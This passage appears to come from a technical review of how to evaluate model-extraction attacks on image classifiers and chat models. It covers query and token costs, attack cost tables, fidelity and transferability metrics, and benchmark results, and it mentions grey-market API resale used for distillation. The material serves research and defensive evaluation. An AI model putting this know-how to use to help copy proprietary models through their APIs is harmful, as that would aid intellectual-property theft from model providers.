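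Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, estimates that datasets used to fine-tune models on example answers contain around a million prompts. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 13 times that number, and DeepSeek's original 150,000 are about 15% of it. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It does not say how many fewer, so the number of queries an attack needs is unknown, even when the number sent has been reported.

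### Counting tokens for language models

Image queries to one service usually cost about the same, so counting them is a reasonable way to compare attacks, but a query to a chat model might produce one word or a long proof. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training language models, lists two public fine-tuning datasets. Tülu 3 has about 1 million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 has 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. OpenThoughts 3 has about 20% more prompts but 20 times as many tokens. It contains long worked reasoning, averaging more than 8,000 tokens per prompt.

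Evaluators should report input and output tokens separately, because providers usually charge different rates for them. If the provider also charges for reasoning that it hides or summarises, evaluators should list those tokens separately too, since the attacker pays for them but cannot train on them.

Long conversations raise the input count in a way that is easy to overlook. With many APIs, the developer sends the whole conversation again at each turn. If every turn adds L tokens and there are n turns, the total input is

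L + 2L + … + nL = L × n(n + 1) / 2.

A ten-turn conversation with 1,000 tokens per turn contains 10,000 tokens of text, but the attacker sends up to 55,000 because each request can repeat the earlier turns. This difference matters for attacks on coding and tool use, where one task can take many turns. Some providers charge less for repeated text, so the evaluator should say whether the price includes such a discount.

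The full cost of copying a model also includes the attacker's accounts and the computing power to train the substitute. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that researchers who attacked public APIs reported what they paid for queries, but left out the cost of training and of finding a suitable architecture and settings. What the target cost to build is even harder to estimate, and nobody can calculate how much money the attacker saved without it.

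### When one request runs the model many times

A service that explains its predictions may run its model many times for each request. SHAP, a popular method for tabular models, divides the credit for a prediction among the columns of a row. To do this exactly for the lender's model, a program could set each column to either the applicant's value or a reference value and run the model on every combination. Ten columns give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so 100 explanations would require 102,400 runs. Practical tools often take shortcuts, but a single explanation can still require many runs.

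Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say whether they are counting requests from outside or all evaluations of the model. The number of requests determines whether the attacker stays within a limit and, if the service charges by the request, how much the attacker pays. The number of evaluations shows how much work the service did and how many of the model's predictions contributed to the answers.

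If the service stops returning explanations, an attacker can still compute them by sending the altered rows as ordinary queries, but each explanation in the example then takes 1,024 requests. An attack that needed 100 requests with explanations switched on would need 102,400 without them. If a paper reports only "100 explanations", readers can't tell which service the attack threatens.

A counterfactual explanation gives the attacker the model's decision for two rows, the one submitted and the one returned, so a thousand requests can produce 2,000 labelled rows. Evaluators should report both the number of requests and the number of labelled rows. If they report only requests, an attack that uses counterfactuals will appear to use fewer labelled rows than it does.

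### Drawing a curve and pricing it

Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity. With only one result, such as 90% fidelity after 20,000 queries, readers cannot tell whether 5,000 would have done nearly as well.

The attack by Miura and colleagues on CIFAR-10, which uses gradient explanations, shows why both comparisons help. After 20 million queries, their copy had an accuracy of 91.61%, about ten points higher than the 81.13% they got by reproducing an earlier data-free attack with the same number of queries. Their own attack had already reached 81.13% after 2.5 million queries, so someone who needed only that accuracy would need one-eighth as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the number of queries per training image falls from 400 to 50.

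The same kind of curve works for other goals, with a suitable measure of success on the vertical axis. Researchers also compare evasion attacks by running time. If the substitute is pretrained, the curve should begin at zero queries. Otherwise, an open model that already solves 60% of the test problems would appear to have learned all of that from the target. The section on measuring copied language models covers how quickly the curve then rises for them.

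The horizontal axis can show money instead of queries. Suppose an attacker tries to copy a chat model's skill at mathematics by sending it 1 million prompts, 900,000 for training and 100,000 for validation. Assume rates of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These rates are invented because prices differ between models and change often. An evaluator would use the provider's list prices on the day of the experiment.

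In one version of the attack, the attacker asks for short answers of 500 tokens. In the other, the attacker lets the model reason at length and pays for 8,000 output tokens per prompt, but sees only the answer and a summary of the reasoning, which together take up 1,000 tokens.

| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Input tokens per query | 200 | 200 |
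| Output tokens charged per query | 500 | 8,000 |
| Cost of input | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of output | $12,500 | $200,000 |
| Cost of training the substitute | $3,780 | $6,480 |
| Total | $17,280 | $207,480 |

The training cost is based on a substitute with 8 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With long reasoning, the attacker trains on 1,200 visible tokens for each of 900,000 prompts, or 1.08 billion tokens. One pass through them takes 5.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the pass in 36 hours, for $108 at an assumed $3 an hour. The table includes 20 trial runs of three passes each. Even so, training accounts for only about 3% of the total cost with long reasoning, compared with 22% for short answers.

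A real attacker may pay much less than the list price. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market where Chinese customers get access to Claude for as much as 70% to 90% below official prices. Resellers use up free sign-up credits, split subscriptions between customers, and sell logs of their conversations to companies that train models. At those discounts, the long-reasoning queries would cost between $20,100 and $60,300 instead of $201,000. But some resellers secretly send requests to a cheaper model, so some of the outputs the attacker buys may not come from the target. List prices are a better basis for comparing attacks, because anyone can check them. To estimate an attacker's actual spending, an evaluator can add a second figure with the assumed discount.

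Plotting results against dollars instead of queries can change which attack looks better. An attacker could buy a million short answers for $13,500, but only about 67,000 answers with long reasoning for the same amount. If a million answers with long reasoning produced a somewhat better copy than a million short answers, long reasoning would look better on a plot against queries but could still look worse on one against dollars.

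## Measuring a copy of an image classifier

The other axis of the cost curves in the previous section measures how good the copy is, which depends on its purpose. A copy meant for sale should give correct labels, while one meant for preparing adversarial examples should behave like the target, including its mistakes.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, gave these goals names that later researchers adopted:

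- Task-accuracy extraction aims for a copy that does the task as well as the target, or better.
- Fidelity extraction aims for a copy that gives the target's answers on a stated kind of input, usually ordinary test pictures.
- Functionally equivalent extraction aims for a copy that gives the target's answer on every possible input, including random static.

Testing can't confirm functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard (no efficient solution is known), even for someone who has the weights of both. They also described networks that return zero for almost every input, so an attacker must search for the exceptions. With 8-bit pixels, such a network with only 30 neurons in its hidden layer could require about 10²⁴ queries.

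Those are worst cases, and the same researchers did recover some two-layer networks by algebra, from targets that returned raw scores at 64-bit precision. But a high test score doesn't prove that a copy is functionally equivalent, so anyone who reports such a copy should explain how they recovered the parameters. The weights don't have to match the original's exactly. For example, if a network uses ReLU neurons, a common type, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

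Some attackers want to copy only part of a model, such as its ability to recognize trucks and cars. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work by Okada and colleagues in which substitutes scored higher on a few classes than on all of them, with the same query budget. For such an attack, an evaluator should test the copy only on pictures from the classes the attacker wants.

### Accuracy, fidelity and joint accuracy

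Let f be the target and f̂ the copy. The test set has N pictures x₁ to x_N with true labels y₁ to y_N, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

joint accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

Joint accuracy, which Oliynyk and colleagues introduced in *Attackers Can Do Better*, is the share of pictures that both models get right. Evaluators can use it to split fidelity into the correct answers and the mistakes that the copy reproduced.

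Of the 44 papers on stealing image classifiers that Oksuz and colleagues compare, 26 report accuracy without fidelity. Accuracy is enough if the attacker only wants a working classifier, provided the paper also gives the target's accuracy. A copy with 85% accuracy is nearly as accurate as a target with 86%, but much less accurate than one with 97%. For any other purpose, accuracy can mislead because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, a copy can do well on the task and still often disagree with the target. Reporting both measures takes almost no extra work once the target has labelled the test set.

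### One result, picture by picture

*Attackers Can Do Better* describes label-only attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers in enough detail to work through by hand. One target was SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters and 91.76% accuracy. The other two were versions of ResNet-34, which has about 21 million parameters. The researchers trained one from scratch (93.61% accuracy) and started the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet (97.14%).

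Each target faced 180 attack configurations, which combined three substitute architectures, three sets of pictures, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing queries. The budgets leave out another 5,000 pictures that the attacker used for validation, so the largest attacks took 50,000 queries under the counting rule in the previous section.

In one configuration, the attacker sent 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and used the answers to train a pretrained ResNet-34. On the 10,000 test pictures, the copy had an accuracy of 96.67%, a joint accuracy of 92.15% and a fidelity of 93.50%. Those figures and the target's accuracy determine every cell of this table:

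| | Target right | Target wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy right | 9,215 | 452 | 9,667 |
| Copy wrong, same label as target | 0 | 135 | 135 |
| Copy wrong, different label from target | 146 | 52 | 198 |
| Total | 9,361 | 639 | 10,000 |

The copy reproduced 9,215 of the target's 9,361 correct answers, or 98.4%, but only 135 of its 639 mistakes, or 21.1%. It correctly classified 452 of the pictures that the target got wrong, which is why it was about three points more accurate than the target. That would suit a firm selling a rival service, but an attacker who needed to know where the target fails would have learned much less than the fidelity of 93.50% suggests.

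Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this gap to mistakes being harder to learn, but there may be a simpler reason here. The attacker used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures for training or validation, so the target must have learned from many of the same pictures. Networks usually label their own training pictures almost perfectly, so the answers the attacker collected probably contained few mistakes to learn.

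Their other results give some support to this explanation. With 1,000 queries, the copy reproduced about 32% of the target's mistakes. With 45,000, it was better at the task but reproduced 21% of them. The researchers also ran the attack with pictures from CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same ten classes, on which the target presumably made more errors. The share of mistakes reproduced then rose from about 33% to 42% as the number of queries increased, even though overall fidelity reached only 90.26%.

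SimpleNet shows the same pattern, but the pretrained target does not. The copy of that model reproduced 51% of its mistakes after 45,000 queries with CIFAR-10 pictures. The target and its copy both started from ImageNet weights, and Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that similar training made the mistakes easier for the copy to learn. Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, and nearly the same training pictures, might also make many of the same mistakes even if neither had learned from the other.

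### Does the target's accuracy limit fidelity?

When the copy and the target had the same architecture, fidelity never exceeded the target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues infer that the target's accuracy acts as a limit on fidelity. As an empirical tendency this is useful, but it isn't a mathematical bound. Counting pictures gives

fidelity = target accuracy − correct answers missed + mistakes reproduced,

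with every term as a share of the test set. In the example above, that is 9,361 − 146 + 135 = 9,350. Fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy whenever the copy reproduces more mistakes than it misses correct answers, and a perfect copy of a poor model would have a fidelity of 100%.

In a counterexample from the same study, a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet reached a fidelity of 91.95%, higher than SimpleNet's own accuracy of 91.76%, because it missed 141 of SimpleNet's correct answers but reproduced 160 of its mistakes. The study's comparison with earlier work includes another counterexample, from Pape and colleagues, with a fidelity of 94.09% and a target accuracy of 93.70%. Both margins are small, but Jagielski and colleagues found a wider one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where fidelity was 93.4% and test accuracy about 90%.

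### What a model would score without querying the target

Two good classifiers agree on most pictures because both are usually right. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports that pairs of identically configured classifiers trained on separate halves of a dataset agreed with each other about as often as each was correct. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that this still roughly holds when both networks are trained on the same pictures and only the randomness of training differs. Two such networks with 93.6% accuracy would agree on about 93.6% of test pictures, although neither had copied the other.

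This makes a fidelity of 93.50% hard to interpret on its own. For comparison, an evaluator can train a second substitute on the same pictures with their true labels instead of the target's answers, and measure how often it agrees with the target.

Jagielski and colleagues ran this comparison against a large classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They queried it on the roughly 1.3 million training pictures in ImageNet and obtained a copy with a top-five fidelity of 96.24% (a looser score, which considers a model's five most likely classes). The same network trained on ImageNet's public labels, without queries, scored 95.11%, so the queries added 1.13 points. With a tenth of the pictures, they added 1.40 points, raising the score from 84.96% to 86.36%.

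An evaluator should report the score without queries next to the attack's fidelity. The difference estimates how much the target's answers contributed beyond what true labels would have. But it may understate the attack's value to a thief who has unlabelled pictures and would otherwise have to pay people to label them.

Another way to allow for chance agreement is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed for comparing image classifiers with one another and with people. It looks only at whether two models are right or wrong on the same pictures. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on a share

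c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of pictures. With c_obs as the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For the copy in the table, c_obs = (9,215 + 135 + 52) / 10,000 = 0.940 and c_exp = 0.907, so κ is about 0.36. The copy trained on CINIC-10 pictures has a κ of about 0.42, so its errors overlap more with the target's, even though its fidelity is about three points lower.

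When two models differ in accuracy, their error consistency (κ) cannot reach 1 (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, 2025). A copy that is right on 96.67% of pictures cannot share all the errors of a target that is right on 93.61%, so κ could not have exceeded 0.67 here. κ also doesn't take into account which wrong label each model gave, so it can supplement fidelity but not replace it.

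### Agreement on which pictures?

Fidelity depends heavily on the test inputs. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target's training pictures and settings, and varied only the randomness of training. Fidelity was 93.4% on test pictures, but 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random pixels. Using the same random seeds for the copy as for the target raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%, because small differences in how graphics chips carry out arithmetic were enough to change the course of training.

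Xiao, Hu and colleagues report a similar result in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025) for a ResNet trained on CIFAR pictures. A standard attack reached a fidelity of 94.25% even when the attacker had the target's architecture, initial parameters, training data and optimizer settings. A real attacker may therefore fall short of 100% without making an error. An evaluator can run this privileged attack to estimate a realistic score, but that score reflects only one training method, and a better method may beat it.

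An average can also hide a lot of uncertainty about individual pictures. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied classifiers of medical images, then made thousands of slightly different versions of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, fidelity stayed near 96%, and no version disagreed with the original copy on more than about 4.4% of the X-rays. But different versions disagreed on different X-rays, and for 30% to 74% of the X-rays, at least one version gave a different answer from the original copy. The share depended on the attack and on how many units they switched off.

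That last measure, called ambiguity, counts an X-ray if even one of the 5,000 versions labels it differently, so it will tend to grow as researchers add versions. The versions also came from disturbing one finished copy, and copies trained separately by 5,000 attackers might differ more or less than these versions do. The result is still a good reason not to treat a copy with 96% fidelity as interchangeable with the target when a decision about one patient depends on it.

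### What the attacker believes about the copy

An attacker usually has no access to the evaluator's test set, so they have to judge the copy on a validation set. If the validation images are unlike those the target normally handles, that judgment can be badly wrong.

Oliynyk and colleagues measured the gap with pictures from CINIC-10 and from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. All the attacks below used a pretrained ResNet-18 to copy the pretrained ResNet-34.

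| Attacker's pictures | Queries for training | Fidelity on the attacker's validation pictures | Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 5,000 | 96.46% | 72.14% |
| Generated | 20,000 | 97.10% | 69.16% |
| Generated | 45,000 | 97.50% | 74.00% |
| CINIC-10 | 5,000 | 78.65% | 84.06% |
| CINIC-10 | 20,000 | 81.83% | 89.12% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 83.48% | 91.76% |

With 45,000 generated pictures, the attacker would have expected a nearly perfect copy, but the copy disagreed with the target on about a quarter of real pictures. The generated pictures were too easy to classify, since most came from short prompts such as "dog photo", with instructions to avoid blur, cropping and more than one animal. For birds, the researchers had to name about thirty kinds, because the plain prompt kept producing birds of the same size and colour.

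CINIC-10's pictures are harder than CIFAR-10's, so the attacker would instead have underestimated the copy, by about eight points at the largest budget. The attacker would still have ranked the three budgets correctly. With generated pictures, by contrast, the copy appeared to improve slightly between 5,000 and 20,000 queries when it had got worse by about three points.

Evaluators should report both scores, since the test score measures how good the copy is and the validation score shows what the attacker could have known. They should also use the validation score to choose training settings and stopping points, as Oliynyk and colleagues did. Tuning the attack on the test set gives the attacker information that the threat model may rule out. Evaluators should also keep the test set intact. Oliynyk and colleagues advise in their review against using some of its pictures for the attack, because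 that makes small differences from earlier papers' results hard to interpret.

### Transferability

Transferability measures whether adversarial examples made for the copy also fool the target. If x′ᵢ is an altered version of picture xᵢ, then

transferability = (number of i with f̂(x′ᵢ) ≠ f̂(xᵢ) and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)) / (number of i with f̂(x′ᵢ) ≠ f̂(xᵢ)).

The denominator counts only the altered pictures that fooled the copy. Papers don't always state what they divided by, and the choice changes the result. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 pictures, 800 of them fool the copy, and 200 of those also fool the target. Transferability is 25% by the formula above, but 20% if the evaluator divides by all 1,000 attempts.

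The formula in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* needs care for the same reason. It counts the cases where "if x′ fools the copy, it fools the target" is true, and in logic that statement is also true whenever x′ fails to fool the copy. Applied to all 1,000 attempts, the formula would count the 200 that failed to fool the copy as successes and give 40%. The paper avoids this by defining x′ as an example that has fooled the copy. The last term also has a misprint, comparing the target's answer on x′ with itself instead of with its answer on x.

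A bigger obstacle to comparison is that papers set different limits on how much the attacker may change each picture. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings from 12 papers and found limits from 0.01 to 0.9. If 1 stands for the full range from black to white, as is usual, the smallest limit lets each pixel move by about 2 or 3 of its 255 steps and the largest by about 230. Larger changes generally fool more models, so a paper with a high limit can report high transferability for a mediocre copy. The papers also differ in which pictures they alter and how.

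Oliynyk and colleagues measured transferability between 0% and 16%, including for copies with high fidelity. They used DeepFool, a method that looks for very small changes, and suspect that the changes were too slight to carry over to the target. A low score may therefore reflect the method more than the copy. They left transferability out of their comparison with earlier attacks. It is still useful for comparing copies within one study, as long as the evaluator alters the same pictures for every copy, with the same method and the same limit on the size of the changes. Including a model that never queried the target would show how many examples transfer without any copying.

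### Ablations

Many attacks combine several techniques, and a good final score doesn't show which of them helped. In an ablation study, the researcher removes or changes one part at a time and keeps the rest the same. Oliynyk and colleagues did this for three ways of choosing queries, using generated pictures and a ResNet-18 substitute. Active learning, which picks the pictures expected to be most informative for the partly trained substitute, raised fidelity from 73.40% to 78.55% at 10,000 queries against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. Across all three targets and four budgets, it beat random choice in nine of twelve comparisons. All three losses came at 1,000 or 5,000 queries, perhaps because the substitute had been trained on too few pictures to rank the rest well.

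Adversarial augmentation, which adds altered pictures near the substitute's class boundaries, was less reliable. At 10,000 queries, it gained 2.84 points against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch but lost 3.79 against SimpleNet. A test against only one of these targets would have missed this difference.

Jagielski and colleagues found a much larger effect in an ablation that compared ordinary training on the target's outputs with MixMatch, a method that also learns from pictures the attacker never sent to the target. With 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, MixMatch raised fidelity from 53.61% to 88.79%. Both methods used the same number of queries, so the improvement came from the unlabelled pictures and the way MixMatch uses them.

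An evaluator comparing substitute models can easily change two things at once by accident. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and the same target, *Attackers Can Do Better* reports a fidelity of 51.01% for a SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch and 82.50% for a ResNet-18 substitute that started from ImageNet weights. The 31-point difference could come from the architecture, the pretraining or both. Training ResNet-18 from scratch as well would show how much came from pretraining.

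### Repeated runs and sampling error

Fidelity on 10,000 test pictures is an estimate, and another 10,000 pictures would give a slightly different one. Its standard error is approximately

√(F(1 − F) / N),

where F is the fidelity. For F = 0.935 and N = 10,000 this is 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point, so the 95% range runs from about 93.0% to 94.0%. Two decimal places in a results table suggest more precision than the test can provide.

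Results also vary when the attack is repeated, because the attacker may query different pictures and training is random. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 94.41%. The usual sampling formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but it overestimated the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5, which puts the actual standard deviation at about 0.15. The formula treats every picture as equally likely to be misclassified, whereas most test pictures are easy enough that nearly every run gets them right.

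Those runs all used one well-tuned training procedure and the full training set. The results of an attack with 1,000 queries could vary much more, so evaluators should repeat the whole attack, including the choice of queries, and report the spread. Jagielski and colleagues ran five trials of each attack in their MixMatch comparison. Oliynyk and colleagues tested 180 configurations and apparently trained one substitute for each. In one case, their copy scored about three points lower with 20,000 generated pictures than with 5,000, a drop too large for test-set sampling to explain. Only repeated runs could show whether the extra pictures or an unlucky training run caused it.

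When two scores come from the same N test pictures, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting only the pictures on which they differ. If b pictures count towards only the first score and c towards only the second, the difference is (b − c) / N and its standard error is about √(b + c) / N. For the SimpleNet copy whose fidelity exceeded the target's accuracy, b was 160 and c was 141. The difference is 0.19 points with a standard error of 0.17, which could easily be chance. The Fashion-MNIST gap of about 3.4 points is far too large to be chance, so it is better evidence that fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy. When the evaluator compares two attacks, b is the number of pictures on which only the first copy matched the target, and c is the number on which only the second did.

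## Measuring a copy of a language model

Counting matching answers, which measures fidelity for an image classifier, is almost useless for text. A chat model could explain why the sky is blue in thousands of acceptable ways, so a good copy's answer could have no sentence in common with the target's. Even the target would fail this test against itself, because services usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, rejects exact equality as a measure of success for this reason.

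Pretraining gives the substitute some of the finished copy's abilities before the attack, so the copy's score alone can't show what the attack added.

### Measures that work for text

An attacker who wants a useful model cares most about its capability, which the evaluator can measure with tests such as school mathematics problems. To find out whether the copy also resembles the target, the evaluator has to compare the copy's answers with the target's.

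To compare free text, evaluators often use BERTScore. A separate language model turns every token of both answers into a vector that depends on the words around it. The program then matches each token with the most similar token in the other answer. If P is the average similarity for the copy's tokens and R is the average for the target's tokens, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Even unrelated English sentences get a high raw score, so evaluators usually rescale it to (F1 − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score for unrelated sentences. A rescaled score of 1 means the texts are identical, 0 means they are no more alike than two random sentences, and negative scores are possible. Another method, which needs less compute, turns each whole answer into one vector and compares the two vectors. Either method can miss a small but important difference, such as the one between "take 5 mg" and "take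 50 mg".

On closed questions, which have a fixed list of options, the chosen option serves as a label. The evaluator can count how often the copy and the target choose the same option, as with image classifiers. The evaluator can also count agreement separately on the questions the target gets wrong, where it is better evidence of copying.

If the service returns token probabilities, the evaluator can compare them directly. Give both models the same opening words, and let p(t) and q(t) be the probabilities that the target and the copy assign to token t. The total variation distance is

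½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|,

which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the opening is "The capital of Australia is", and the target gives 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.06 to "Sydney" and 0.04 to everything else. The copy gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.01) = 0.20, although both models would usually write "Canberra". A service that returns only the top 20 tokens forces the evaluator to lump the rest together, which can make the distance look smaller than it is but never larger. The two models also need the same vocabulary, or their tokens won't line up.

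### Testing whether anyone can tell the models apart

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies a standard statistical method to language models, testing whether two sets of answers came from the same source. The tester collects answers from a reference model and from a commercial service to check whether the service is really running that model. The tests use a kernel, a formula that scores how alike two texts are. The tester concludes that the models differ if answers resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source, by more than chance would explain.

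Testing whether a copy differs at all from the original is too strict for most copies. An 8-billion-parameter imitation of a 70-billion-parameter model will differ from it somewhere, and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial difference. A result of "different" therefore doesn't distinguish a good copy from a bad one. It's more useful to report how reliably a tester can tell the copy from the original.

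Hasan does this with a game. An adversary sees an answer and guesses whether the target or the copy wrote it. Someone guessing blindly is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is

|accuracy − ½|.

The targets were a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, and the substitutes were smaller models from the same families. Hasan trained each substitute on the target's answers to 4,000 prompts and tested it on another 1,000. For the Llama pair, a classifier built on a small language model called DistilBERT identified the source of 64.9% of answers before the substitute's training and 54.5% afterwards. With a classifier built on another model, RoBERTa, the share fell from 65.7% to 49.9%. An evaluator who used only RoBERTa would have concluded that the copy was indistinguishable from the target.

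In another version, a chat model saw both answers to a prompt and had to pick the target's. Such judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so Hasan asked the judge about each prompt in both orders and kept only the prompts where it picked the same answer both times. On those prompts, the judge was right 65.8% of the time when the other answer came from the untrained Qwen substitute and 58.1% when it came from the copy. The filter removed 36% and 47% of prompts, respectively. Counting the judge as right on half of the removed prompts lowers its accuracy to 60.2% and 54.3%, so the filtered figures overstate how well the judge did.

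A useful check, which Hasan did not run, is to play the game with two batches of answers, both from the target. The adversary should be right half the time. A higher score would mean the experiment has a flaw, such as a different length limit for each batch.

### Two reference points

Similarity scores for text have no natural pass mark, so an evaluator should report two more numbers next to the copy's score. One is the substitute's score before the attack. The other is the target's agreement with itself, which the evaluator gets by sending each test prompt to the target several times and comparing the answers with one another. The share of the gap that the attack closed is then

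(copy's score − substitute's score before training) / (target's agreement with itself − substitute's score before training).

The numbers below are invented. Two attackers copy the same chat model, starting from different substitutes.

| Similarity to the target's answers (invented) | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute before training | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Finished copy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
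| Target compared with itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the gap closed | 60% | 30% |

A's attack is better even though B's copy is better, because most of B's score comes from the starting model, which B could have downloaded without sending any queries. The score of 0.43 should be compared with the target's own score of 0.50 rather than with the maximum of 1.

The upper reference point for capability is the target's score on the same tasks. If the substitute solved 60% of problems before the attack and 66% after it, and the target solves 80%, the attack closed 30% of the gap.

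The target's agreement with itself is only a reference point, because a copy can exceed it. Suppose the target answers a closed question "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time. Two of its answers will match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a copy that always answers "A" will match it 70% of the time. The ratio is also unreliable when the two reference points are close together, because a small random change in the copy's score then causes a large change in the ratio. Evaluators should report the three raw scores alongside the ratio and use the same sampling settings for all three.

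Results from Liu and colleagues show how much the starting score can matter. While testing a defence, they measured how often several models chose the same answer as the target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 508 multiple-choice questions. The small model they used as the substitute agreed with the target on 27.8% of questions before any attack. Copies made with two of the attacks agreed on 25.2% and 25.4%, so on this measure those attacks achieved nothing. A third copy reached 46.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own chat version of the same small model, agreed on 70.5% without taking part in any attack.

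### Six attacks on one target

In the main experiment of their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues gave six attacks 1,000 queries each to copy Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the substitute. They measured capability as the copy's average accuracy on six public tests, covering science, general knowledge, common misconceptions, everyday reasoning, pronouns and school mathematics. They measured fidelity as the rescaled BERTScore between the copy's and the target's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts. They also measured repetition, as the share of four-token sequences in an answer that had appeared earlier in the same answer.

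| Attack | How it trains the substitute | Average accuracy | Similarity (BERTScore) | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Directly on the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | On the answer text extracted from replies to templated prompts | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | By comparing the substitute's own attempts with the target's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
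| SODA | Continues from the SeqKD copy, teaching it to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | Against a second network that tries to tell the two models apart | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | On answers to questions it generates from templates and earlier replies | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

SODA, SeqKD and Model Leeching are within 0.07 points of one another on accuracy. If the test questions are a random sample, the standard error of each average is about 0.47 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. On similarity, however, Model Leeching scored 0.073 and SeqKD 0.337. Liu and colleagues suggest that Model Leeching can preserve solutions without reproducing the full form of the target's responses, because it trains only on the extracted answer text. The low similarity might not matter to an attacker who wants a model that solves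 problems, but it would matter to one who wants to pass the copy off as the original.

The copies with equal averages also differed widely on individual tests. Model Leeching's copy scored 63.35% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while SeqKD's scored 58.64%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Model Leeching's copy scored 77.48% and SeqKD's scored 84.84%. GAD's copy had the highest GSM8K score (86.05%) and the lowest MMLU score (35.10%). A copy intended for one purpose is therefore better judged by its score on the relevant test than by its average.

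QEDKS had the highest similarity, but it led SeqKD by only 0.012, and its accuracy was two points lower. The target's agreement with itself on the similarity scale is unknown. Liu and colleagues collected one set of answers from the target, which always chose the most probable token. Under that setting the target would nearly repeat itself, so its self-agreement would be close to 1. Self-agreement would be lower for a customer who uses random sampling, but no result in the benchmark shows how much lower.

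More seriously, the benchmark does not give scores for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so nobody can tell how much of the 61.10% came from the attack. It also omits the target's own accuracy, and without either score, the size of the gap the attacks were meant to close is unknown. Published scores for the two models can't safely fill in for the missing ones, because results on these tests vary with the prompt and the scoring method. But the researchers have released their code, so an evaluator could run the same tests on the untrained model.

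The smallest SeqKD attack provides a rough substitute for the missing baseline, the untrained model's scores. It used 100 queries and updated the model once for every 32 examples, so it made only about three small updates, which are unlikely to have changed the model much. That copy scored 60.70% on accuracy and 0.343 on similarity. If the untrained model's scores are close to these, SeqKD's 1,000 queries raised accuracy by less than half a point and did not improve similarity. The benchmark would still be a fair comparison of what the six attacks do to a model, but it would be weak evidence that any of them copied the target.

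The change may have been so small partly because few of the queries resembled the tests. Four of the attacks, including SeqKD, drew their prompts from a pool that was 80% ordinary chatbot requests. Less than 9% of the pool came from the training portions of the datasets used in the tests.

### When more queries make a worse copy

Liu and colleagues repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries.

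| Attack | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
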